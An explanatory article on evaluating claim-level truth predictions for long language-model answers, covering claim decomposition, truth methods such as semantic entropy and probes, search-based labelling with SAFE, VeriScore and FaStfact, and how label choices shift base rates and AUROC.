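# How Claim-Level Truth Predictions Are Evaluated

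## What is scored when a long answer is checked claim by claim?

Claim-level truth prediction assigns a number to each factual statement in a text written by a large language model. The number should be high if the statement is true and low if it is false. Language models often state falsehoods as fluently as facts, a failure usually called hallucination. If the numbers are reliable, a reader can check only the doubtful statements. Researchers have proposed dozens of procedures for producing these numbers. To find out which ones work, they need a set of statements, the number each procedure gave each statement, and an independent verdict on whether each statement is true.

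Short answers are easy to score. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, pairs "How many symphonies did Jean Sibelius compose?" with the reference answer, seven. The model's reply makes one claim, which can be checked against the reference. A request such as "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue" comes with no reference answer, and the reply may run to several paragraphs, partly right and partly wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave this mixture as a reason a yes-or-no judgment of the whole text is inadequate. They instead split the text into small statements and judged those, an approach most later work shares.

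### The pipeline

Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, describe an open-source Python library that carries out the whole procedure and includes more than 30 ways of producing the numbers. On PyPI's *TruthTorchLM* page, where Python users download the library, the developers call a single score for a long text "neither practical nor useful". The library works through these steps instead:

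1. A user or a test set supplies a question.
2. A language model writes a long answer.
3. A language model splits the answer into *claims*, which are short, self-contained factual statements. This step is *decomposition*.
4. A *truth method* gives each claim a number, its *truth value*.
5. A separate procedure gives each claim a *label*, supported or unsupported. The library uses SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in which a language model judges the claim from Google Search results.
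6. A metric compares the truth values with the labels.

Someone who only wants to know which parts of an answer to distrust can stop after step 4. Labels and metrics are needed to evaluate the truth method itself.

Yaldiz and colleagues treat each claim, paired with its truth value, as a separate sample and compute their metrics over all the claims in the dataset. A modest number of questions therefore gives a fairly large test set. They drew 50 questions from FactScore-Bio, which asks for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini yielded 1,290 claims, about 26 per biography, and those from Meta's smaller Llama-3-8B yielded 1,764, about 35 each.

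Step 5 uses the word "supported" because Min and colleagues define factual precision relative to a given knowledge source. A label therefore shows whether the source supports the claim, and it can differ from the facts if the source is wrong or doesn't cover the claim.

### Splitting the answer

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the FActScore procedure, defines a claim as a short statement containing a single piece of information. Sentences are too big to check as single claims. If a sentence gives the right birth date but the wrong birthplace, the checker has to call it "partly supported", and two checkers may well disagree about what "partly" covers.

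Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, print the prompts they used to split long answers into claims. They instructed the model to list every factual claim as a separate sentence, to add no commentary, and to make each sentence understandable without the original text, with full names in place of pronouns. An example in the prompt turns a paragraph about Mount Everest into six such sentences and omits its chatty sign-off. One pass often left sentences with more than one claim, so they ran a second pass over every item from the first.

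Yaldiz and colleagues publish one full decomposition, for the question about Andrew Shue. Llama-3-8B wrote the biography, and GPT-4o-mini split it into 25 claims. The opening sentence, which describes Shue as "an American actor, producer, and former professional soccer player", became three claims, one for each occupation. The first is "Andrew Shue is an American actor", and the other two repeat his full name so that each claim can be understood alone.

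All three are true, but much of the rest is not. The biography gives Shue's birth as January 20, 1967, in South Orange, New Jersey, but he was born on February 20 of that year in Wilmington, Delaware. It also states that an injury ended his soccer career in 1994, but he played for the Los Angeles Galaxy in 1996. None of the four films and television series in the answer is among his credits, and he co-founded the social networking site CafeMom, not MySpace. The claim "Andrew Shue is married to Amy Robach" was true from 2010, when he married the journalist, until they divorced in 2023, so the right label depends on the date.

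Splitting the biography into claims also introduced flaws of its own. The list includes both "Andrew Shue is a producer" and "Andrew Shue has worked as a producer", which state the same fact. Another claim still combines an injury, a forced retirement and a year. Some details were lost, including that one character is the older brother of the main characters. The made-up role in *Mallrats* became three claims (that Shue starred in the film, that he starred alongside Jason Lee, and that he starred alongside Jeremy London), while the made-up role in *The Breakfast Club* became one.

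The way an answer is split into claims affects its score. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, as does any evaluation that treats each claim as one sample, so the *Mallrats* invention counts three times as much as the *Breakfast Club* one only because of the sentence's grammar. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) warns that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise fact-checking results, and notes that the field had no standard way to compare extraction methods.

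### What a truth value is

In TruthTorchLM, a claim's "truth value" is the score a truth method gives it, not a verdict of "true" or "false" as in logic. The verdict is given by the claim's label. If a false claim has a high truth value, the truth method has made a mistake, and the purpose of the evaluation is to count such mistakes.

Truth methods produce their scores in different ways. In verbalized confidence, the crudest method, the user asks the language model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The theory is that a model will keep giving the same answer if it has learned it. SAPLMA is a small classifier trained on the language model's internal activations, using labelled examples of right and wrong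 answers. Other methods search documents or the web for evidence. SAPLMA can't be used with every model because it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually provide.

Different methods score claims on different scales. Some produce numbers between 0 and 1. Others produce numbers from minus infinity to 0, such as methods that average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its own words. On that scale, −0.2 is a high score and −1.5 is a low one. Many of the methods were originally measures of uncertainty, where a high number means doubt, and changing the sign turns these into truth values. Even on a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean that 88% of claims with that score are true. For scores to have that meaning, a researcher has to *calibrate* the method by using labelled data to map its scores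 to probabilities that match observed frequencies. Without calibration, readers can safely assume only that a higher score is meant to indicate a better chance of truth.

### Applying a truth method to a single claim

Most truth methods take two inputs, a question and a short answer to it. A claim from the middle of a biography is an awkward fit, because nobody asked a question to which it is the answer. TruthTorchLM handles this with *claim check methods*, which take a claim and return a truth value. Some of them are wrappers around existing truth methods. The library has three wrappers by default, and Bakman and colleagues, largely the same research group, set out three strategies of this kind. Take the claim that Shue was born in South Orange:

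- **Naive application.** The truth method receives the original request, "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue", as the question and the claim as the answer.
- **Question generation.** A language model writes a question that the claim would answer, such as "Where was Andrew Shue born?" The truth method receives this question and the claim.
- **Question-and-answer generation.** A language model writes the question, and the model that wrote the biography then answers it afresh. If the new answer agrees with the claim, the truth method scores the new answer. If it disagrees, the claim gets the worst possible score (infinite uncertainty, in the formula of Bakman and colleagues).

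Naive application did worst in the experiments, and question-and-answer generation generally did best. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores helped further, with a few exceptions. The ranking makes sense because a biography can begin in hundreds of ways, so a low probability for "Andrew Shue was born in South Orange" as a reply to the original request may only reflect that the model could have started somewhere else. Asking a specific question removes most of that noise, but it does not help with an error that the model repeats every time. If Llama-3-8B reliably answers "South Orange", the false claim will get a good score.

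The library also has claim check methods that do not wrap anything. One of them, AnswerClaimEntailment, uses generated questions, several answers to each, and an entailment model (a program that estimates whether one text follows from another). Outside the library, *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) introduces Claim Conditioned Probability for the same purpose. This method uses the probabilities of the model's words and removes the uncertainty about which claim to make next and how to phrase it, since neither affects whether the claim is true. That leaves the uncertainty about the particular value the model stated, here the town.

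### Grading the writer and grading the predictor

Claims and labels also serve a different purpose, which is easy to confuse with the testing of truth methods. They can grade the language model that wrote the answer. FActScore is a grade of this sort. For an answer y it is

f(y) = (number of supported claims in y) / (number of claims in y),

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions that the model responded to. When Min and colleagues had people check biographies by ChatGPT in 2023, the result was 58%. There is no truth value anywhere in this calculation. It needs only the labels.

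As Min and colleagues point out, FActScore measures precision but not recall. A model can raise its score by declining to answer or by writing very little. Omissions don't lower the score either, because only the claims in the answer are checked. The biography of Shue, for example, loses nothing for leaving out *Melrose Place*, the series that made him known. To address this, the researchers who introduced SAFE proposed F1@K, which combines the share of claims that are supported with a recall term. The recall term is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of facts a reader is assumed to want. Like FActScore, F1@K evaluates the model that wrote the answer.

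A truth method's grade depends on how well its scores agree with the labels, and it can differ greatly from the grade of the model that wrote the claims. If a model writes biographies in which nine claims out of ten are false, its FActScore is very low, but a truth method that scores every true claim above every false one has separated them perfectly. If 95% of the claims are true and the truth method assigns random scores, the model has a high FActScore, but the truth method's scores are useless for telling true claims from false ones.

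The names can make it hard to distinguish grading the model that writes the claims from testing the method that predicts whether they are true. FactScore-Bio is named after FActScore, a grade for writers, but Yaldiz and colleagues use it to test predictors. "Precision" in FActScore is the share of supported claims among all the claims the model wrote, while the precision of a truth method is the share of supported claims among those the method predicted to be true. F1@K and the ordinary F1 score differ in the same way.

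The two tasks have one number in common, the *base rate*, which is the share of claims in a test set that are supported. This share is more or less the writer's result, but for the predictor it is a condition of the test, fixed before the truth method scores any claims. It changes whenever researchers switch to a different writer or to harder questions.

### A ten-claim example

The table below uses invented answers and scores to show how a metric works, because Yaldiz and colleagues print the 25 claims about Andrew Shue without truth values or labels. Answer A is a biography of a well-known person and Answer B is a biography of an obscure one. In this example, we assume that the same model wrote both answers and the same truth method scored all ten claims on a scale from 0 to 1.

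| Claim | Answer | Truth value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A (well-known person) | 0.95 | supported |
| A2 | A | 0.90 | supported |
| A3 | A | 0.88 | unsupported |
| A4 | A | 0.85 | supported |
| A5 | A | 0.80 | supported |
| A6 | A | 0.70 | supported |
| B1 | B (obscure person) | 0.60 | unsupported |
| B2 | B | 0.50 | supported |
| B3 | B | 0.40 | unsupported |
| B4 | B | 0.30 | unsupported |

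Six of the ten claims are supported, five of the six in Answer A and one of the four in Answer B, so the base rate is 0.6. Every claim in Answer A scores higher than every claim in Answer B. The truth method does less well within each answer. In A, the false claim A3 scores higher than three true ones, and in B, the false claim B1 scores higher than the only true one.

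## Why is each claim a separate sample?

In the ten-claim example, five of the six claims in Answer A are supported. A yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer can't reflect both the five true claims and the false one. If an answer counts as true only when every claim in it is supported, Answers A and B both count as false, although A is mostly right and B is mostly wrong. If a majority is enough, Answer A counts as true and the false claim, A3, is overlooked. The truth values in Answer A average 0.85, close to the 83% of its claims that are supported, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell that A3 is the claim to check.

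A claim mostly avoids this problem because one verdict can cover all of it. Like a quiz answer, it is a short response with one score and one verdict, so researchers can apply existing metrics for quiz answers to claims unchanged. Yaldiz and colleagues report results for both quiz questions and biographies. With Llama-3-8B, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.68 on biographies. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The gap suggests that claims in biographies are harder to judge than quiz answers, although the labels also come from different places, reference answers for the quiz questions and web searches for the biographies.

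Splitting answers into claims also yields far more samples. Bakman and colleagues asked two models 50 questions from each of two collections. The biography requests produced 1,290 claims from GPT-4o-mini and 1,764 from Llama-3-8B. LongFact-Objects, which covers 38 topics with questions such as "What is known about the World Trade Organization?", produced 1,049 claims from GPT-4o-mini and 1,780 from Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B supplied 70% more samples from the same LongFact-Objects questions because its answers broke into more claims.

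Scoring whole answers would have left only 50 samples per model and collection. An AUROC of 0.7 computed from 50 answers, half of them correct, has a standard error of about 0.07. The 15 methods that Yaldiz and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B's biographies all score between 0.636 and 0.698, so 50 samples would hardly have been enough to distinguish them. However, claims from the same answer are not independent, so 1,764 claims provide less information than 1,764 separate questions would.

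### Larger and smaller units

Researchers can evaluate whole answers without labeling each one correct or incorrect. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, averaged the claim scores within each answer and correlated the averages with the share of claims that were correct. On biographies, the best method for each model reached a correlation between 0.60 and 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Such a score could help a user decide which of several answers to distrust, but it doesn't show which claims within an answer were scored wrongly. In the ten-claim example, Answer A averages 0.85 and Answer B 0.45, which is the right order, so the method isn't penalized for the misplaced scores of A3 and B1.

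Sentences are the easiest unit to extract because ordinary software can find them without a language model. But they often mix true and false material. Llama-3-8B, for example, wrote one sentence that combined Andrew Shue's real work as a producer with an invented role in MySpace. With a yes-or-no label, the whole sentence has to be marked unsupported, including the true part.

Bouchard and colleagues measured how much this matters by splitting the same answers both ways, which gave about five claims for every sentence. A language model then compared each claim and each sentence with the relevant Wikipedia article. For biographies, it marked these shares as correct:

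| Model that wrote the biographies | Claims correct | Sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 41.1% |

The base rate drops by 26 to 30 points even though the text is the same. Part of the drop may be because Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims but kept every sentence.

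A second language model also graded samples of 400 claims and 400 sentences from each of four models. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences. The higher agreement on claims supports the idea that a yes-or-no verdict suits a claim better than a sentence. It doesn't prove that the claim labels are right, because both graders can make the same mistake.

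*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller unit, the *entity span*, which is a name, date, place or citation exactly as it appears in the answer. In the sentence about Shue's birth, the spans would be "January 20, 1967" and "South Orange, New Jersey, USA". The method is meant to flag errors while the model is still writing. Claims don't suit that purpose because a decomposer has to wait for a complete sentence and then rewords it, so the claim no longer lines up with particular words in the answer.

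Obeso and colleagues collected long answers from several models and gave them to Claude 4 Sonnet, which had access to web search. It marked the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. They then used these labels to train *probes*, small classifiers that take the language model's internal activations and give every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

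On LongFact answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.87, a version that also trains small additions to the language model's weights had 0.90, and semantic entropy had 0.71. With each method's cut-off set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported entities, the stronger probe caught 72% of the hallucinated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%. These results don't show that the entity is a better unit than the claim, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled answers and semantic entropy used none. The labels were also noisy. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

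In one of their experiments, probes trained only on short quiz answers stayed about 0.10 behind in AUROC when tested on long answers, however many quiz answers the training set included. Success on short questions is therefore weak evidence of success on long text, at least for trained detectors.

The main weakness of using entities, as Obeso and colleagues acknowledge, is that many errors lie in a relation between real things. MySpace and Andrew Shue both exist, and only the link between them is false. Unlike an entity span, a claim states that link. In practice, Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure sometimes marked longer phrases. One from a legal text, "at his residence in San Diego", is already close to a claim.

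### Fitting short-answer methods to claims

Bakman and colleagues tested the three workarounds described earlier on 19 truth methods. Question-and-answer generation, in which the truth method scores the model's fresh answer to a question about the claim, generally did best, probably because the fresh answer is in the model's own words. GPT-4o-mini worded the claims, even those taken from Llama-3-8B's biographies, so the probability Llama-3-8B assigns to a claim's wording partly reflects another model's style. With five questions per claim, averaging the five scores worked better overall than keeping the lowest or the highest. Even with these workarounds, the methods did noticeably worse on claims than on TriviaQA's short answers, and worse on LongFact-Objects than on biographies.

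Bouchard and colleagues had much less success with questions. They wrote one question per claim, sampled six answers to it and measured how well the answers agreed. Over ten combinations of model and question set, the best scorer of this type had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65. A simpler method did better, at 0.67 to 0.79. It samples ten more answers to the original request and checks whether each of them implies the claim. By their formulas, checking a 25-claim answer takes 11 extra model calls with this method and 176 with the questions.

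Bakman and colleagues attribute the difficulty of writing good questions to the small size of the claims. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she was also a comedian and a writer, so varied replies don't indicate an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. The sample questions in Bakman and colleagues' own prompt have both faults. "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?" reveals the answer, and a question asking for Abraham Lincoln's most significant historical contribution has several right answers.

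The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Bakman and colleagues compared ways of reusing short-answer methods, and the best of those can still perform worse than a method designed for long text. The question-based scorers also differ, because Bouchard and colleagues compared the new answers only with one another. If a model reliably replies "Wilmington" when asked where Shue was born, the answers agree and the false claim about South Orange gets a high score. Question-and-answer generation would detect the mismatch because it also compares the reply with the claim.

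Asking about a claim separately can also reveal errors that comparing full answers misses. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, describe a model that gets a person's profession wrong at the start of a biography and then invents a career to match. Further samples of the biography make similar claims, so the invented ones look well supported. But when the model is asked only about the profession, in a fresh session, its answers vary. Fan and colleagues combine the two signals. They trust a claim less if the model's separate answers contradict it, and they carry some of that distrust over to the claims that follow. They report better results than earlier methods on biographies and LongFact questions.

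### What a set of claims leaves out

Like FActScore, a test of truth methods ignores omissions, because it covers only statements that the model made. Several groups have tried to measure omissions when grading the model that wrote the answer. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls using a preset number of facts, as F1@K does, coarse and potentially unreliable, and instead compares answers with a collection of reference texts. *VeriFact* (2025) uses lists of reference facts, and acknowledges that the quality of its recall measure depends on how complete those lists are. These measures can't simply be added to a test of truth methods, because a missing fact has no score to compare with a label.

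*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a list of independent yes-or-no checks cannot capture the factual quality of an answer. An account of how an everyday object got its modern form may state every milestone correctly but put them in the wrong order. Each claim would pass, and a truth method that scored them all highly would get full marks even though the answer misleads the reader.

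Another drawback is that every claim counts equally. Bakman and colleagues print GPT-4o-mini's answer about the games company Blizzard Entertainment, which was split into 17 claims. Five are about its successful franchises, with one claim that it has them and one for each of four titles. Three more are that it is renowned for quality, for storytelling and for community engagement, which are hard to verify with a web search. Only one claim gives the founding year. A truth method that handles franchise names well and dates badly would score well on this answer.

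Grades for writers have the same weakness. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested existing factual-precision measures on answers with errors in key information and found that the scores barely changed. Weighting claims by importance would be the obvious remedy, but the paper acknowledges that it isn't clear where the weights should come from. *MAD-Fact* (2025) proposes having several strong models answer the same question and giving a fact more weight the more of them mention it. This makes importance measurable, but it assumes that the facts language models usually mention are the ones that matter.

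### How much the split matters

Because the samples come from a decomposer, a different decomposer produces a different test set from the same model answers, and the base rate can change. In the ten-claim example, if A3 had been split into three false claims, as happened with Shue's invented role in *Mallrats*, 6 of 12 claims would be supported and the base rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. If A3 gave a person's birth year correctly and the birthplace wrongly, and the decomposer had separated the two, 7 of 11 claims would be supported, a base rate of 0.64.

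Outright mistakes in splitting seem uncommon. Two researchers in Bouchard's group checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misreported the original answer, 13 that made no sense without their context, and three omissions. *VetScore* (2026), on answers to veterinary questions, describes a similar check of 120 passages. Eleven had problems, most often a slight shift in meaning. Correcting the splits by hand changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120.

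The size of a claim is harder to settle, because a claim can be faithful to the text and still contain more than one fact. Even a short claim can be partly correct. "Andrew Shue was born on January 20, 1967" has the right day and year but the wrong month. *TriQua* (2026) points out that under strict checking, one wrong detail fails the whole claim, including the correct parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the opposite error in an analysis of misjudged claims, where the model tended to mark composite claims as supported when the evidence covered only part of them. Large claims can therefore lower or raise the base rate, depending on how strict the checker is.

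Splitting a statement into smaller claims does not always help, because it can remove context that a checker needs. *FaithLens* (2025) split claims into two to four facts each and accepted a claim only if every fact passed, which improved error detection "to a certain extent". Because earlier studies found that splitting does not consistently help all checkers, *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a decomposer to produce claims of the size that makes a given checker most confident. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), the method in *Distill and Align Decomposition*, which fits the decomposer to the checker, raised macro-F1, a measure of labelling accuracy that weights each class equally, by up to 6.24 points.

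These experiments all measure how well a checker labels claims. The comparison by Bouchard and colleagues shows the effect on truth methods more directly. For every model and question set, the best AUROC was lower on sentences than on claims, and the gap between methods also changed. On GPT-4o-mini's biographies, checking claims against fresh full answers scored 0.774, while asking questions about the claims scored 0.623. On sentences, the two approaches scored 0.695 and 0.690, so someone who had tested only on sentences would have concluded that the choice between them hardly mattered.

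## How does a web search label a claim?

Long answers have no answer key, so Yaldiz et al. and Bakman et al. take their labels from SAFE. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

### SAFE step by step

Take the claim that Shue was born in South Orange, New Jersey. The searches below are invented to show how the procedure works.

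1. The model makes the claim self-contained. The biography has "He was born", which is useless as a search query, so the model replaces "He" with "Andrew Shue".
2. The model checks whether the claim is relevant to the question. A birthplace belongs in a biography, so this claim passes. SAFE removes claims that fail.
3. The model writes a search query, such as "Andrew Shue place of birth", and receives a few results from Google.
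4. The model reads the results and writes another query in light of them. If one result mentions only that Shue grew up in South Orange, it leaves his birthplace open, and the next query might be "Andrew Shue born Wilmington Delaware". The model repeats this step until it reaches a fixed limit.
5. The model reasons over everything it has found and gives a verdict. If a result names Wilmington as the birthplace, the verdict should be "not supported".

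In the last step, a model that only matches names might still accept the claim that Shue was born in South Orange based on a search result that says Shue grew up there.

Yaldiz and colleagues give example settings for this procedure on the library's PyPI page. GPT-4o-mini is the *rater*, the model that writes the queries and gives the verdict. `max_steps` limits the number of searches per claim to 5, and `num_searches` sets the number of results from each search to 3, so the rater receives at most 15 results per claim. Labelling the 1,764 claims from Llama-3-8B's biographies could therefore take up to 8,820 searches. `max_retries` is 10 and limits how often the rater may try again after producing output that the program can't use.

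Like several later systems, SAFE gives the rater only the short snippets that appear under each search result, not the web pages themselves. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) puts the average snippet at about 24 words, so fifteen results provide roughly 360 words of evidence, many of them in sentences that break off halfway.

### "Not supported" is weaker than "false"

A verdict of "not supported" means that the rater didn't find enough evidence for the claim. It may have found evidence against the claim, as with Shue's birthplace, or nothing that settles the matter. The claim that Shue helped to develop MySpace would probably get this verdict for lack of evidence, because a search would return articles about the founders of MySpace and about CafeMom, but probably no page stating that Shue had no part in MySpace.

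The label is right in that case because the claim is false. But a true claim about a little-known person can get the same label if the search finds nothing to support it. In the ten-claim example, three of the four claims about the obscure person in Answer B are unsupported, and we can't tell from the labels alone whether those claims are false or just undocumented.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) measured how often each situation arises. Three people judged 320 claims from language models' answers to a wide range of prompts, using up to ten Google results per claim. They judged 176 claims (55%) supported, 9 (2.8%) contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The evidence therefore contradicted only 6% of the 144 claims that an evaluator would label "unsupported".

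Conflicting evidence accounted for only 7 of the 135 inconclusive claims. Some claims were too vague to check, such as one that a systematic review on a given topic appeared in a given journal in 2019, which didn't identify the review. In other cases, the search results covered the parts of a claim but not the connection between them. For instance, a page may confirm that a person worked at a company and that the company launched a product, but not that the person was involved in the launch.

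The share of contradicted claims is much higher in Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They built a Japanese test set of 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media. Professional annotators judged every claim against web pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
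|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Impossible to evaluate, such as an opinion | 175 | 9.1% |

Here, refuted claims make up 31% of those that were either refuted or lacked enough information. The questions probably explain part of the difference from Song and colleagues' result, because false rumours attract official denials. The rules for combining verdicts also matter, because when one of a claim's three annotators found evidence for or against it and the other two found none, that evidence decided the label.

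Even so, lack of evidence was more than twice as common as refutation. For almost all the claims that lacked evidence, the annotators had pages to read but couldn't settle the claim from them. Claims had 9.4 candidate pages on average, and only two had none.

### Turning the verdicts into two classes

Most metrics in this field need exactly two classes, so researchers have to decide what to do with claims that the evidence doesn't settle. They can count these claims as false, drop them from the test set, or keep them as a third class.

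Suppose that in the ten-claim example the evidence contradicts A3 and B1, while B3 and B4 are unsupported only because the search found nothing useful. The truth values and the six supported claims stay the same.

| Treatment of B3 and B4 | Claims tested | Base rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Drop | 8 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Keep as a third class | 10 | 0.60 supported, 0.20 contradicted, 0.20 undecided | 0.58 against contradicted claims, 1.00 against undecided claims |

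Each AUROC value is the fraction of pairs in which the supported claim scores higher than the other claim. The six supported claims and the two contradicted ones, A3 and B1, form 12 pairs. Only A1 and A2 score above A3, while five supported claims score above B1, so 7 of the 12 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.58. Counting the undecided claims, B3 and B4, as false adds 12 more pairs. All six supported claims score above both, so 19 of the 24 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC rises to 0.79.

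The truth method looks fairly good when claims that the web doesn't cover are counted as false, but it is not much better than guessing when they are dropped. Keeping them as a third class shows that this method is excellent at picking out claims that the web doesn't cover and poor at picking out claims that the web contradicts, which explains the difference. A real truth method could easily show the same pattern, because a language model tends to be unsure about obscure facts, which a search is also least likely to confirm.

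Dropping undecided claims may avoid that problem, but it would also remove many of the errors that the truth method is meant to catch, because invented details often leave no trace online. For example, Llama-3-8B gave Shue a role in *The Breakfast Club*. A search would probably turn up a cast list without his name, which a strict rater might treat as missing evidence rather than a contradiction. Keeping undecided claims as a third class avoids both problems, but a single AUROC then no longer summarises the result, so the researcher has to report at least two.

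The choice can change the base rate even more on real data than in the example. Among Song and colleagues' 320 claims, the base rate is 55% if inconclusive claims count as false and 95% if they are dropped. Among Niwa and colleagues' claims, it is 49% if all unsupported claims count as false, 53% after removing only claims that are impossible to evaluate, and 79% after also removing those without enough information.

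The main search-based systems make different choices:

| System | Counted as unsupported | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't settle | irrelevant claims |
| VeriScore (Song and colleagues) | claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't settle | unverifiable content, before any search |
| FaStfact (Wan and colleagues) | refuted claims, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence | irrelevant and unverifiable claims |

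Song and colleagues merged contradicted claims with inconclusive ones because so few were contradicted. Wan and colleagues have the rater choose among five verdicts and merge them only when calculating the final score, so a researcher can later see why a claim failed. Their system also distinguishes two kinds of claims that people often call "unverifiable". It drops subjective or ambiguous claims, which no search could settle, and counts clear claims as unsupported when the search found too little evidence.

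It is unclear how TruthTorchLM treats irrelevant claims. On the PyPI page, Yaldiz and colleagues list "irrelevant" as one of SAFE's three labels, but they don't explain whether such claims count as false or are left out of the metrics. Bakman and colleagues used SAFE's original code with its default prompts and settings, and they link to the file that rates claims. They mention only supported claims, which count as correct, and unsupported claims, which count as incorrect. The published claim counts are totals after decomposition, so if the library drops irrelevant claims, its metrics cover somewhat fewer claims than those counts. The effect is probably small for biographies, where nearly every claim is about the person, but anyone repeating the experiment on broader questions would need to check how irrelevant claims are handled.

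### Choosing which claims to search for

Song and colleagues developed VeriScore largely because they thought SAFE sent the wrong claims to the search. SAFE's extraction prompt, taken from FActScore with little change, splits everything in a text into claims, including opinions and personal stories. Some of these claims are trivial, such as "3.2 is a number". The relevance check should remove many of them, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed claims worth checking. Revising 100 claims and checking their relevance was also slow, taking 35 minutes with GPT-4 when run one after another.

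Song and colleagues instead extract only *verifiable claims*, each of which describes a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. The extractor works through the text one sentence at a time, but it also sees up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it goes. It is meant to ignore advice, fiction and opinions. In GPT-4's answers, it found about two claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 per sentence in creative stories.

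Three people then compared the claims that the two systems extracted from 120 texts, and they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The test was a little unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues, to save time and money, left out its relevance check, which is meant to remove the kind of trivial claims the judges complained about.

Wan and colleagues found similar faults when they manually reviewed SAFE's claims from a single answer. They judged 39 of 57 claims faulty, mostly for being repetitive or too vague. The relevance check had also removed a definition of a priori knowledge from an answer about the kinds of knowledge. The check can therefore discard a claim central to the question, though one answer is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

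Even when a test is restricted to verifiable claims, some remain undecided because ten search snippets can't always settle them. Song and colleagues gave their judges 320 claims that VeriScore's extractor had already selected as verifiable, and 42% were still inconclusive.

Another problem is that irrelevant claims can inflate precision, the share of claims that are supported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of training language models to be more accurate, using VeriScore, which gives credit for any supported claim, even one unrelated to the question. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that answered at length. One training method rewarded supported claims regardless of relevance, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained irrelevant claims.

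Irrelevant claims affect tests of truth methods too. If they are mostly true, keeping them raises the base rate of true claims. If they are also common knowledge, most truth methods will give them high scores, so the results will look better than they would on only the claims a reader cares about.

### Giving the rater more evidence

VeriScore searches once per claim, using the claim itself as the query, and gives the rater up to ten results. The judges found 35.6% of the top results useful and 13.3% of the tenth results. A single search uses fewer resources than SAFE's series of queries, but VeriScore can't follow up on a result that only partly answers the question, such as the one about where Shue grew up.

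Wan and colleagues think that the snippets are the main weakness. Snippets are so short that the rater often has to call a claim inconclusive even when a page in the search results would settle it. FaStfact downloads the full pages, which average about 7,050 words. The rater couldn't read all of that for every claim, so the program gives it only the passages that share the most distinctive words with the claim.

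To pay for the extra reading, FaStfact skips the search for easy claims. In a step called *pre-verification*, the model that extracts the claims also labels each one from memory, choosing from "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant" and three less certain options. FaStfact accepts the label without a search only if it is one of the three definite ones and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold. The savings are large. Using the same underlying language model for each system, Wan and colleagues counted these tokens per answer:

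| System | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|
| SAFE | 49,622 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 |
| FaStfact | 5,615 |

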